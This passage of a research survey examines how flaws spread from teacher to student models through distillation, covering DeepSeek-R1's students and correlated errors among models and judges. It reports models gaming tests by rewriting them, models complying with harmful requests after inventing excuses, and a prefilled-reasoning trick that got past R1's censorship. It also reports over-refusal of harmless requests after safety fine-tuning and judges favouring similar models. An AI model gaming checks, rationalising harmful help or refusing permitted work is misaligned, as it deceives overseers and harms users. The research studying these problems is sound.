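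The difference comes from how often the student makes the mistake itself. If the student makes it with probability p and the teacher with probability q, the usual method pushes the student's log-odds of making it, log(p/(1 − p)), at the rate

2η p(1 − p) × (log-odds of q − log-odds of p),

where η is the learning rate. The variant pushes at the rate 2η(q − p). For a teacher at 20% and a student at 0.07%, leaving out η, these come to 0.008 and 0.4, so the usual method starts about fifty times more slowly. The formula predicts the direction well but not the exact speed, because a change to one token's probability also affects others.

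Students that start slowly can still acquire the mistake with longer training, as three of eight Qwen students did when training ran for 210 steps. Students that already made it in as few as 0.1% to 0.3% of their answers picked it up within 42 steps. A flawed teacher could also pass on a rare error while correcting a common one. One student often ran past the end of the list, and when the flawed teacher corrected this, the student began ending lists early. A sound teacher corrected the same habit without that side effect. Something similar may explain why harmful behaviour passed so readily in Askin and colleagues' experiments, where the original Llama already gave some harmful answers.

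If this holds for ordinary errors, a shared teacher would first strengthen mistakes that its students already make occasionally. Students with the same base model probably make many of the same mistakes. Developers could also miss these mistakes in testing. When Li and colleagues tested Qwen students that had acquired the mistake by always taking the most probable token, the students looked nearly perfect. The mistake appeared when the students sampled their answers, as models usually do in products.

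### Flaws that nobody implanted

The clearest example of a naturally occurring flaw is the cheating on number puzzles that Khalifa and colleagues' student models picked up from o4-mini. Without being told to, o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution. The researchers kept every record that passed the tests, as developers commonly do, so the successful cheats stayed in the training data. After fine-tuning on this data and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96% of its final answers by rewriting the test, one of o4-mini's tricks. On HumanEval, a standard programming test, the share of its passing solutions that cheated rose from 3% to 38%. As a control, the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning and repeated the same reinforcement learning. The model then hardly cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles properly.

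Another flaw came from the layout of the training records. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) describes a coding student trained on records of successful work by OpenAI's o3-mini, which often put its reasoning and its tool calls in separate turns. The student learned to write turns that contained only reasoning and never called a tool. After the researchers joined each piece of reasoning to the action that followed, the same records made good training data. Any developer who trained a student on the unedited records could have had the same problem, though a student that never uses its tools is unlikely to be released to customers.

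Reasoning habits also pass easily from teacher to student. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-8B was trained on 40,000 traces by Kimi K3, only 10.6% of which contained any backtracking (going back over earlier steps). Qwen3-8B backtracked in every answer before this training and in 12.6% of its answers afterwards. A model that rarely backtracks could miss errors it would once have caught. But Kimi may not usually backtrack so rarely, because the prompt asked for concise traces and Kimi had seen the recorded answer. Two developers who prompt the same teacher differently could therefore end up with students that have quite different habits.

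The evidence on overconfidence is harder to interpret. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) found that when students got questions wrong that they had answered correctly before distillation, many of the errors were fluent, made-up answers. It attributes these to overconfidence that the teacher had acquired in RLVR. But comparing a student before and after distillation cannot show whether the overconfidence came from the teacher or from distillation itself. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) explains how distillation alone could cause it. If the teacher can see evidence that the student cannot, the teacher is rightly certain, and the student learns to sound equally certain without the evidence.

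*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) has a cleaner control because it trained versions of Qwen3-14B that differed only in the source of the confidence scores they learned to state. One version learned from how often the original model's repeated answers agreed. On about 13% of questions, that measure understated accuracy by 38 percentage points, and the version trained on it made the same error. A version trained on scores read from the model's internal activations stayed close to the true accuracy on those questions. Developers who train their models on the same confidence scores could expect them to be overconfident or underconfident about the same questions.

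### From one student to several developers

An experiment with one teacher and one student can show that a flaw can pass from teacher to student and, with a good control, that the student's flaw came from the teacher. It does not measure how often two developers' models would fail together. Dang and colleagues' three runs do not measure this either, because each run had its own teacher and its own student.

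Tang and Yen trained students with different base models on answers from the same teacher. After training on the original teacher's answers, Qwen2.5-7B took the harmful option in 54.4% of scenarios and Granite in 55.3%. If they chose independently, both would take it in about 30% of scenarios. For students of the harm-accepting teacher, the rates were 69.0% and 72.0%, and both would take the harmful option in about 50% of scenarios, again assuming independence. A shared teacher can therefore make joint failures much more common even if the students' choices are uncorrelated. Tang and Yen do not report the scenario-by-scenario comparison needed to tell whether the choices are correlated.

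Real developers also differ in ways that these experiments hold constant. They choose their own prompts, which had a large effect in Askin and colleagues' work. The base model can matter even more, as it did for the Llama model that resisted o4-mini's cheating examples. Inherited habits also don't always lead to errors. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found that the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B uses every type of action used by its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its failed attempts resembled the teacher's work about as closely as its successful ones did.

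Later training may weaken a shared flaw without removing it. After Tang and Yen gave their student models ordinary preference tuning for safety, all of them avoided harm more often. The students of the harm-accepting teacher still did so less often than those of the original teacher, though the gap narrowed from 14.6 to 12.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 16.6 to 7.0 for Granite. Distilling from a sound teacher worked far better in Askin and colleagues' experiments, cutting the rate of harmful answers by corrupted Llama models from 75.3% to 0.4%. That was an easy case because the sound teacher was the original Llama. A company that trains on another developer's model has an uncorrupted copy of its own student to learn from only if it kept the base model's original instruction-tuned version.

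## Reported flaws in models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers

Unless someone has planted a trait in the teacher, researchers have to compare finished models to find out which flaws passed to its students. DeepSeek's R1-distilled models suit this well because they share one teacher but are built on two families of base model, Qwen and Llama. They date from early 2025 and newer models have overtaken them, so tests of them are now useful mainly as evidence of how flaws spread.

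### Separating the teacher from the base model

A researcher can check how R1's traces affected each student by comparing it with the ordinary chat model built on the same base. If a flaw appears in both the Qwen and Llama students after distillation but not before, that suggests the traces caused it, while a flaw found only in the Qwen students may come from Qwen.

Few of these pairs are true before-and-after comparisons. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists each student's starting model, and only the largest Llama student started from a finished chat model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The other five started from base models without a chat model's safety training. DeepSeek documented no safety training for the students either, according to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), although R1 itself went through a stage of reinforcement learning with a safety reward model. A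 small student that helps with a harmful request may therefore have had no safeguards before distillation.

Even a flaw in both families might not come from R1, since fine-tuning on mathematics and code from any source could have the same effect. Testing this also requires a control model with the same base, fine-tuned on similar traces from another teacher. If the control has the flaw too, R1 is not needed to explain it.

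### Compliance with harmful requests

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the largest Llama model trained on R1's answers with the chat model it started from, and R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built from the same base model. The table shows how often each model responded safely to unsafe requests.

| Test | Llama-3.3-70B | Its R1-distilled version | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
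|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of law or company policy | 52.9% | 46.0% | 38.8% | 51.6% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 14.6% | 7.4% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4% | 43.2% | 82.2% | 49.6% |
| Phishing in conversation | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The student was less safe on all four tests, but the only large drop was on the code interpreter test. In the first test's hate and toxicity category, it was 11 points safer than the original Llama. The evidence on smaller students is also mixed. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that the six students together were 2.17% less accurate than their base models at identifying risky content, but gave somewhat fewer harmful responses.

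The students differed from R1 in how safely they responded. On StrongReject, about 300 plainly harmful requests, Jiang and colleagues found that R1 gave safe responses 84.7% of the time, while its students ranged from 19.2% for the smallest to 55.3% for the largest. On requests disguised to get past safeguards, the largest student was slightly safer than R1 (67.2% against 62.8%).

Similar losses occur without R1. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) gave the StrongReject requests to reasoning models from several developers. The reasoning models gave harmful answers 60% to 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the models they were built on. Several are poor controls because they also descend from R1. s1.1 and Phi-4-mini-reasoning were trained on traces from R1, and Nvidia's Nemotron model began as an R1-distilled Qwen. UniReason, a better control because it learned mathematics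 through reinforcement learning alone, had the same problem.

Yong and Bach found that the models often made excuses for harmful requests in their reasoning, then complied. When asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, s1.1 acknowledged the problem, then suggested that the user might be a security professional. Such excuses appeared in 20% to 60% of the cases where a model complied with a harmful request, depending on the model. The researchers searched the 1,000 reasoning traces used to train s1.1 for common phrases such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical" and found none, so the model had not copied the excuses from R1's text.

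Students of a different teacher have also become less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), the teacher was OpenAI's o1-mini, which attackers got past in only 3.1% of attempts. Its students became easier to attack after distillation, although the training was meant to make them safer. But reasoning training does not always have this effect. QwQ-32B-Preview and Sky-T1 started from the same Qwen chat model, and in Jiang and colleagues' tests, QwQ-32B-Preview responded safely to 97.1% of the StrongReject requests and Sky-T1 to 51.4%.

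R1's traces therefore probably weakened its students mostly because they contained too few examples of refusal. Another teacher's mathematics and code traces would also contain too few, so developers using different teachers could independently produce models with the same flaw.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a wider audit, supports this. It compared reasoning models with matching chat models and grouped them by how they had learned to reason. With neutral instructions, toxicity scores averaged 17.7% for the chat models, 31.4% for models trained with GRPO and similar algorithms, and 41.9% for models fine-tuned on reasoning traces. The last two groups contain different models, so the gap between them may not come from the training method. Some other results are hard to interpret. Accuracy on short ethical questions fell from 59.1% to 25.7% in the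 fine-tuned models, but these models refused to answer 82.7% of the questions, so the drop does not necessarily mean their moral judgement was worse.

The best-known figures on DeepSeek's safety come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, which compared the company's own models with four American ones in 2025. CADE Project's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of malicious requests that used a jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that even the most secure DeepSeek model was 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted it from the user's task. DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-R1* is more favorable, rating R1's safety as moderate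 and comparable to that of GPT-4o from May 2024. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of distillation, because the models differ in their base, data and safety training.

### Censorship of topics sensitive in China

R1's censorship is a better candidate for an inherited flaw, because R1 clearly has it and Llama does not. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 usually skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. In an example from eWeek, a user asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, and R1 restated China's claim to the island and made no financial prediction.

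*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of inheritance. The researchers had models list topics they would not discuss, then tested each topic with six requests and counted it as forbidden if the model refused at least half. Llama-3.3-70B answered in every category of China-sensitive topic they report, including Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system, while its R1-distilled version refused in all of them. Even without a control model distilled from another teacher, R1's traces are the likely source, because there is no obvious reason why practice in mathematics would teach a Llama model to avoid Taiwan.

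The Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers are weaker evidence that the flaws came from R1, because Qwen has some of the same tendencies. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified an internal feature linked to Chinese government positions in both a DeepSeek-R1 model and Qwen3.

Researchers disagree about how heavily the student models are censored. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) gave three Qwen students 1,455 prompts on sensitive topics and got very different results from Naseh and colleagues.

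| Student | Censored (Naseh and colleagues) | Refused (Cyberey and Evans) | Skipped reasoning (Cyberey and Evans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.26% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.29% | 32.4% | 75.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.30% | 43.6% | 74.8% |

Naseh and colleagues also found almost no censorship (0.15%) in the Llama student that refused many topics in Rager and colleagues' tests. The studies used different prompts, and some of Cyberey and Evans's came from a dataset whose makers had selected prompts because an older Qwen model refused them.

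A single line break may explain much of the rest. Cyberey and Evans ended their prompt with the marker that opens the model's reasoning, so the model could end its reasoning immediately. DeepSeek recommends adding a line break after the marker to make the model reason. If Naseh and colleagues' software added the line break, their students would have reasoned first and then mostly answered. This is plausible because, in their own experiment, R1 gave full answers to 97.86% of the prompts it had censored when they started its reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeated if necessary. A formatting choice could therefore make two products built on the same student censor very different numbers of questions.

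In another 33% to 44% of cases, the students in Cyberey and Evans' tests skipped their reasoning without refusing, and their answers often followed official positions. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a less visible form of censorship in R1, which mentions sensitive keywords in its reasoning but leaves them out of its final answer. A developer who removed only refusals from R1's traces would keep examples of both behaviors.

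A small amount of censored text is enough to pass R1's censorship on to another model. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen chat model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and to some questions on other sensitive topics, while its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed. The 30 answers were about 3% of the dataset, which would correspond to roughly 24,000 of the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used. The experiment does not show whether the effect depends on the number of censored answers or on their share of the dataset.

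Newer DeepSeek models still censor. CAISI found that V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese state narratives in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with influence campaigns, found that DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests for harmless claims but only 18% of requests for claims critical of China. The gap between these two rates was 55 percentage points for V4 Pro and under 10 for ten of the nineteen models tested. Models distilled from V4 may inherit its reluctance to criticise China.

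Models can also show correlated censorship without a shared teacher. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) points out that governments can impose requirements on what models may produce, so two Chinese companies could train similar refusals independently. It also warns that a generally cautious model may refuse many political requests without any particular political pattern. The comparison with harmless claims in *InfoOps Bench* helps rule this out for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

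### Repetition and needless length

Reasoning models sometimes repeat the same passage until they reach their length limit. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, counted an answer as looping if it contained the same run of 30 tokens at least 20 times. On AIME problems, with little or no randomness in word choice, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 looped in 76% of its answers and the 32-billion-parameter one in 37%.

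In this study's control, OpenThinker3-1.5B, which learned from QwQ-32B rather than R1, looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B itself. The flaw can therefore arise without R1 as the teacher, and a student can loop far more often than its teacher.

Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to steps that the student cannot learn well. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. A student that has not learned which of five possible steps is correct will spread the 70% over all five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact, at 30%, becomes the most probable choice. If the student always takes the most probable option, it restates the fact, returns to the same choice, and loops.

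Sampling words more randomly mostly stops the looping, which is why model providers recommend it. But the students' answers are still longer than the teacher's, because the students still assign too little probability to the useful step.

Looping was more common on hard problems than on easy ones (51% against 13% for OpenThinker3-1.5B). Small models trained on different teachers' answers could therefore loop on many of the same questions simply because those questions are hard for them.

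### Models that name the wrong developer

*Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named another company when asked who made them. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, with some naming more than one. The four that named DeepSeek came from Arcee, Prime Intellect, StepFun and TNG Tech. The TNG model's answer is hardly a mistake, because TNG is known for making models by merging DeepSeek's.

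Distillation could cause a model to misidentify itself if the teacher introduces itself in the training text. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude when pressed, and takes this as a sign that the model had learned from Claude. But a model can also learn a well-known chatbot's name from chatbot text on the web, or it may be guessing. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes a related error, in which models trained on general data refer users to another company's services.

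The name a model gives is a poor guide to its teacher. Microsoft's Phi-4 learned heavily from GPT models but did not have the highest score in the test that flagged Qwen-Max. The Allen Institute for AI appears in the *Just Ask* results under both OpenAI and Anthropic, although the reasoning traces for its Olmo 3 came from QwQ-32B and R1. Olmo 3's other training data may explain the answers.

Release dates sometimes show whether a distilled model learned a behavior in pretraining or from its fine-tuning data. Naseh and colleagues quote an R1-distilled model that called itself DeepSeek-R1 before refusing a question about Tiananmen Square. The Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models used as bases for the distilled models came out before R1, so their pretraining data could not have contained that name, and the distilled model must have learned it from DeepSeek's fine-tuning data. Dates don't help when a model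 calls itself ChatGPT, because text about ChatGPT has been on the web since 2022.

### What repairs removed and what they cost

Fine-tuning can make these models refuse most of the plainly harmful requests they would otherwise comply with. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had R1 write 15,000 refusals with reasoning, then fine-tuned five models distilled from R1 on them. The table shows each score before and after fine-tuning. The harm score runs from 0 to 1, and the safe requests are harmless ones that may sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

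| Student | Harm score on StrongReject | Safe requests refused | Coding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.62 → 0.00 | 18.0% → 72.0% | 12.1% → 10.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.44 → 0.00 | 8.4% → 88.8% | 34.3% → 30.7% |
| Llama 8B | 0.36 → 0.00 | 6.8% → 35.6% | 33.1% → 30.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.30 → 0.00 | 4.8% → 23.6% | 51.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.25 → 0.00 | 4.8% → 18.8% | 53.0% → 52.4% |

One model refuses nearly nine in ten harmless requests, so it is hard to accept Zhang and colleagues' description of the increase in refusals as slight. Most scores in mathematics and science changed little. The repair was less complete against disguised requests. Under one attack, the largest student's harm score fell from 0.73 to 0.27. If several developers used these 15,000 examples, their models might well refuse many of the same harmless questions.

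Adding safety examples during the original fine-tuning may reduce accuracy less than adding them later. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1 with 50 such examples among its 1,000 reasoning traces, and it refused over 95% of harmful requests with no loss of accuracy in mathematics or science. About 37% of its safe answers still contained an excuse for complying, but the model no longer went on to comply.

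Safety examples from another model family can also damage reasoning, so *ThinkSafe* (2026) has each model write its own. Qwen3-1.7B's score on reasoning tests fell by 22.6 percentage points after training on examples from an R1-distilled model of similar size. A weak teacher can cause larger losses. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 48% to 57% of its general usefulness after safety training on traces from the smallest R1-distilled model.

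The best-known fix for R1's censorship is *R1 1776*, a version that Perplexity retrained to answer questions on about 300 censored topics. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship in its answers to their 10,030 prompts. They then compared these answers with the ones they had obtained from the original R1 by starting its reasoning for it. GPT-4.1 judged the original's answer more accurate in 58% of cases. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests.

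Compressing a retrained model could also undo the repair. Perplexity made a smaller version from the 70-billion-parameter Llama student, and Rager and colleagues found that it answered on China-sensitive topics at full precision. When they stored its weights in 8 bits to save memory, it refused ten groups of topics again. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had been serving customers the compressed version while testing the full one. Perplexity fixed this by April 2025. Retraining a student may therefore suppress the inherited behaviour without removing it, so an ordinary technical change can bring it back.

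### What the reported cases can establish

A reported case can show that a flaw exists, and a good comparison can show where it came from, but neither shows how common the flaw is among all the models trained on R1's traces, because people find flaws where they look for them. Researchers looked for Chinese censorship in these models because R1 was Chinese and famous. Fewer would think to check whether a model trained on an American model's answers had picked up an American company's habits.

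Which flaws get reported also depends on which tests are chosen. Kini and colleagues reviewed what the developers of eight well-known models or model families had reported. They found safety tests for most of them but no toxicity or privacy tests for any. A shared flaw in how models handle private information could therefore be widespread without appearing in any list of cases.

The choice of prompts can also exaggerate a flaw. R1 censored all 10,030 prompts in *R1dacted* because Naseh and colleagues kept only those it censored. For a fairer measure, they had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and R1 censored all 30 on 66 of the topics. This result was nearly as bad, but a student's score on prompts chosen because its teacher failed on them still does not measure how often the student fails in ordinary use.

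In Jiang and colleagues' tests on StrongReject, the largest Qwen student responded unsafely to 49.5% of requests and the largest Llama student to 44.7%. As with Tang and Yen's students, these separate rates do not show how often both models fail on the same request, which could be anywhere from 0% to 44.7% of the time.

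## Measurements of shared errors in released models

Released models share many more wrong answers than chance predicts, even when they come from different companies, but the reasons are harder to establish. Researchers measure how often two models fail on the same question by comparing their answers, which leaderboards publish for hundreds of models. Several groups have also collected their own.

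### Agreement on errors, CAPA and effective votes

Kim and colleagues use the simplest measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Models that chose at random would agree in a third of these cases on a four-option test and a ninth on a ten-option test.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that covers all the questions, called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). An older measure, error consistency, looks only at whether each answer is right or wrong, so two models that always gave different wrong answers would count as identical. It also ignores confidence. If one model gives an option 51% and another gives it 49%, they may pick different answers although they hardly differ. CAPA avoids both problems:

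CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is what their accuracy alone would produce,

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option and m is the number of options. Suppose that both averages are 0.8 on a four-option test. Expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. If the models actually agree 75% of the time, CAPA is 0.097/0.347, or about 0.28. A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. The formula treats every question as equally hard, so shared difficulty also raises the score.

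For a larger panel, the effective number of votes is the number of independent models that would be as informative as the whole panel. If the errors of k models all have variance v and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance v(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. The average of n independent models has variance v/n. The two are equal when

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Nine judges with a mean correlation of 0.391 therefore have 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128 = 2.18 effective votes. Adding judges with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/ρ = 1/0.391 = 2.56, so even a hundred more would add less than half a vote.

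### What 349 models had in common

Kim and colleagues used two leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's HELM. For Hugging Face, they started with the 500 most accurate models and kept at most five from any individual who had fine-tuned other people's models. They then used regression to estimate how much each shared feature added to agreement, holding the others constant. The last row of the table adds up the regression's terms for accuracy.

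| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Agreement expected from random choice | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Added by a shared architecture | 7.6 points | Not measured |
| Added by a shared company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.6 points |

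Sharing an architecture or a company increased agreement, but accounted for only a small part of it. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two otherwise average models that shared neither still agreed on 39.8% of their joint errors, about 27 points more than random choice would give. If the regression holds that far from the average, two models that are each two standard deviations more accurate than average would gain 14.5 points of agreement, about the same as the 14.2 points from sharing both a company and an architecture.

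This limits how much of the agreement shared parts can explain, though company and architecture are crude proxies for those parts. Two models with Llama's architecture may have started from different weights, and the regression includes no information about pretraining text, teachers or verifiers. The most accurate models may have more of these in common than less accurate ones do.

Accurate models might also make the same errors because they get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors come mostly from questions with a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. Suppose that the key is wrong on 3% of questions and that good models all give the true answer to these questions and are marked wrong. These questions would make up 6% of the errors of a model marked wrong on half of all questions, but 30% of the errors of a model marked wrong on a tenth of them.

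The errors of some pairs of models suggest a shared component. Two Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed, as expected if Meta built the larger, image-reading model on the other's text-only family. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so on 99.87%, and both were wrong on about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Comparing errors can therefore suggest that models share a component their developers have not disclosed, but it cannot identify the component.

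They also had 20 models score how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions. If 20 employers each ranked the applicants independently at random and interviewed the top quarter, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. With a different model ranking the applicants for each employer, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for every job, so shared error may not explain the whole difference.

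All these models are now old, and on both leaderboards they chose an option without first writing out their reasoning, so the results provide little evidence about what RLVR does. But newer studies find a similar pattern. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured error correlations among 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared panels on mathematics and science questions. The table shows both studies' results alongside those of Gorbett and colleagues.

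| Study | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues, true and false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Chen, mostly easier benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *LLMs as a Jury* | 0.52 | 0.47 |

Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation by 0.02 to 0.10, but most of it remained. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that sharing a provider did not predict correlated errors in simulated financial markets. Two highly capable models from different companies had more correlated errors than two weaker models from the same company. Goel and colleagues likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase.

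### Correlated judges and panels

If a judge model makes the same error as the model it grades, it will accept the wrong answer. Goel and colleagues tested this with nine judges and 39 models on 8,707 questions. The judges marked free-text answers without seeing the correct ones, and similarity between models (CAPA) was calculated from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 when accuracy was held constant. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

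A developer who used such a judge as a verifier, without an answer key, would tend to reward the mistakes that the judge and the trained model share. Goel and colleagues found that strong models trained on labels written by weaker ones improved more when the two were less similar.

The panel of nine judges with 2.18 effective votes comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The judges, from seven model families, decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the correct answer was the most common one among 100 human annotators. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single judge 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

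Kohli then simulated judges that had the same error rates but voted independently, and their majority was correct about 94% of the time. Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the 22-point gap when Kohli grouped the questions into three levels of difficulty, and 13.5% with ten levels. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, and a question that people find easy may still be hard for every model. The sample also includes equal numbers of pairs with low, medium and high disagreement. On the most contested pairs, nine judges that disagree with the human majority may share a reasonable reading rather than a mistake. The kind of error the judges made is better evidence of a common habit. When all nine were wrong, about half of their wrong answers were "contradiction", which was the correct answer for only 16.5% of the pairs.

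Other panels have trailed their best member by more. In *Wavering Oracles* (2026), seven models with a mean error correlation of 0.285 had 2.58 effective votes. Their most common answer was right 88.6% of the time, against 95.3% for the best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

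Correlation is only one reason why a vote can lose to the best model. Suppose three models err independently and are right 90%, 75% and 75% of the time. Their majority is right exactly 90% of the time, no better than the best model alone. Any positive correlation between the two weaker models' errors pushes the vote below 90%. These comparisons are also slightly biased against panels, because the researchers identified the best model after seeing the results, and a user choosing a model in advance might pick a worse one.

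### Questions that every model gets wrong

Correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often a whole panel fails. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong. If the first model fails on questions 1 and 2, the second on 1 and 3, and the third on 1 and 4, then all three fail on question 1. If the third model instead fails on 2 and 3, at least one model answers every question correctly. In both cases, every pair fails together on exactly one question and has an error correlation of zero. A router or vote cannot select a right answer that none of the models gave, so its accuracy is limited by the number of questions on which all the models fail.

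Chen measured shared errors in 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted that all 67 would be wrong on 2.3%. A simpler version of the calculation was accurate for two models, but its prediction for all 67 was too low by a factor of 2.5.

Some of those 17 failures may be grading errors. The best of the 67 models scored 83.6% on these problems, whereas DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on the full set in early 2025. A grading program that rejects correct answers, or a limit that cuts answers short, can cause every model to be scored wrong on the same problem. Chen had already replaced one faulty grader, and the replacement changed Llama 4 Maverick's measured accuracy by 26 points.

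The format of a test also affects how many joint failures it reveals. Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. With options, at least one model answered each question correctly, but without them every model failed the same 10 questions. In a large panel, some weak model will usually guess the right option, so multiple-choice tests can hide questions that none of the models can answer without guessing.

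### Choosing models for a diverse panel

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if errors were independent, the best panel of a given size would consist of the most accurate models. It also shows how correlation changes the choice. In one example, a mixed panel with an average accuracy of 72% answers a question correctly, while a panel averaging 81% gets it wrong because nearly all of its GPT models make the same error.

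Combining different models' answers by vote helps only if the models are about equally accurate. Chen tested all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models and found that, on the harder questions, a group's vote was on average 10 points less accurate than its best member. But among models of similar accuracy, a mixed group of three beat three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points. The error correlation was 0.42 within the mixed group and 0.80 between repeated answers from one model. On MATH-500, where different models' errors were more correlated, the advantage fell to 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

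Measuring error correlation requires questions with known answers. Tieman and Markou looked for a substitute that needs none, based on how differently two models write. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shorten the responses separately and together. If C is the compressed length, the distance between responses x and y is

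(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

Suppose two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 when joined. The distance between them is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. If they shared more phrasing and structure, the joined text would compress further and the distance would be smaller. Length and common characters also affect compression, so Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation with the bytes of each response in random order and removed the part of the original distance that the shuffled version predicted. The remainder reflects how the models order and structure their text.

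Pairs of models that wrote more differently gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks. With accuracy and similarity of meaning held constant, the average correlation between difference in writing and shared wrong answers was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). This effect is modest, and it was clearly distinguishable from zero on only four of the ten benchmarks. Two stronger methods of measuring similarity of meaning weakened the average correlation to −0.128 and −0.106, with negative correlations on nine and eight benchmarks, respectively.

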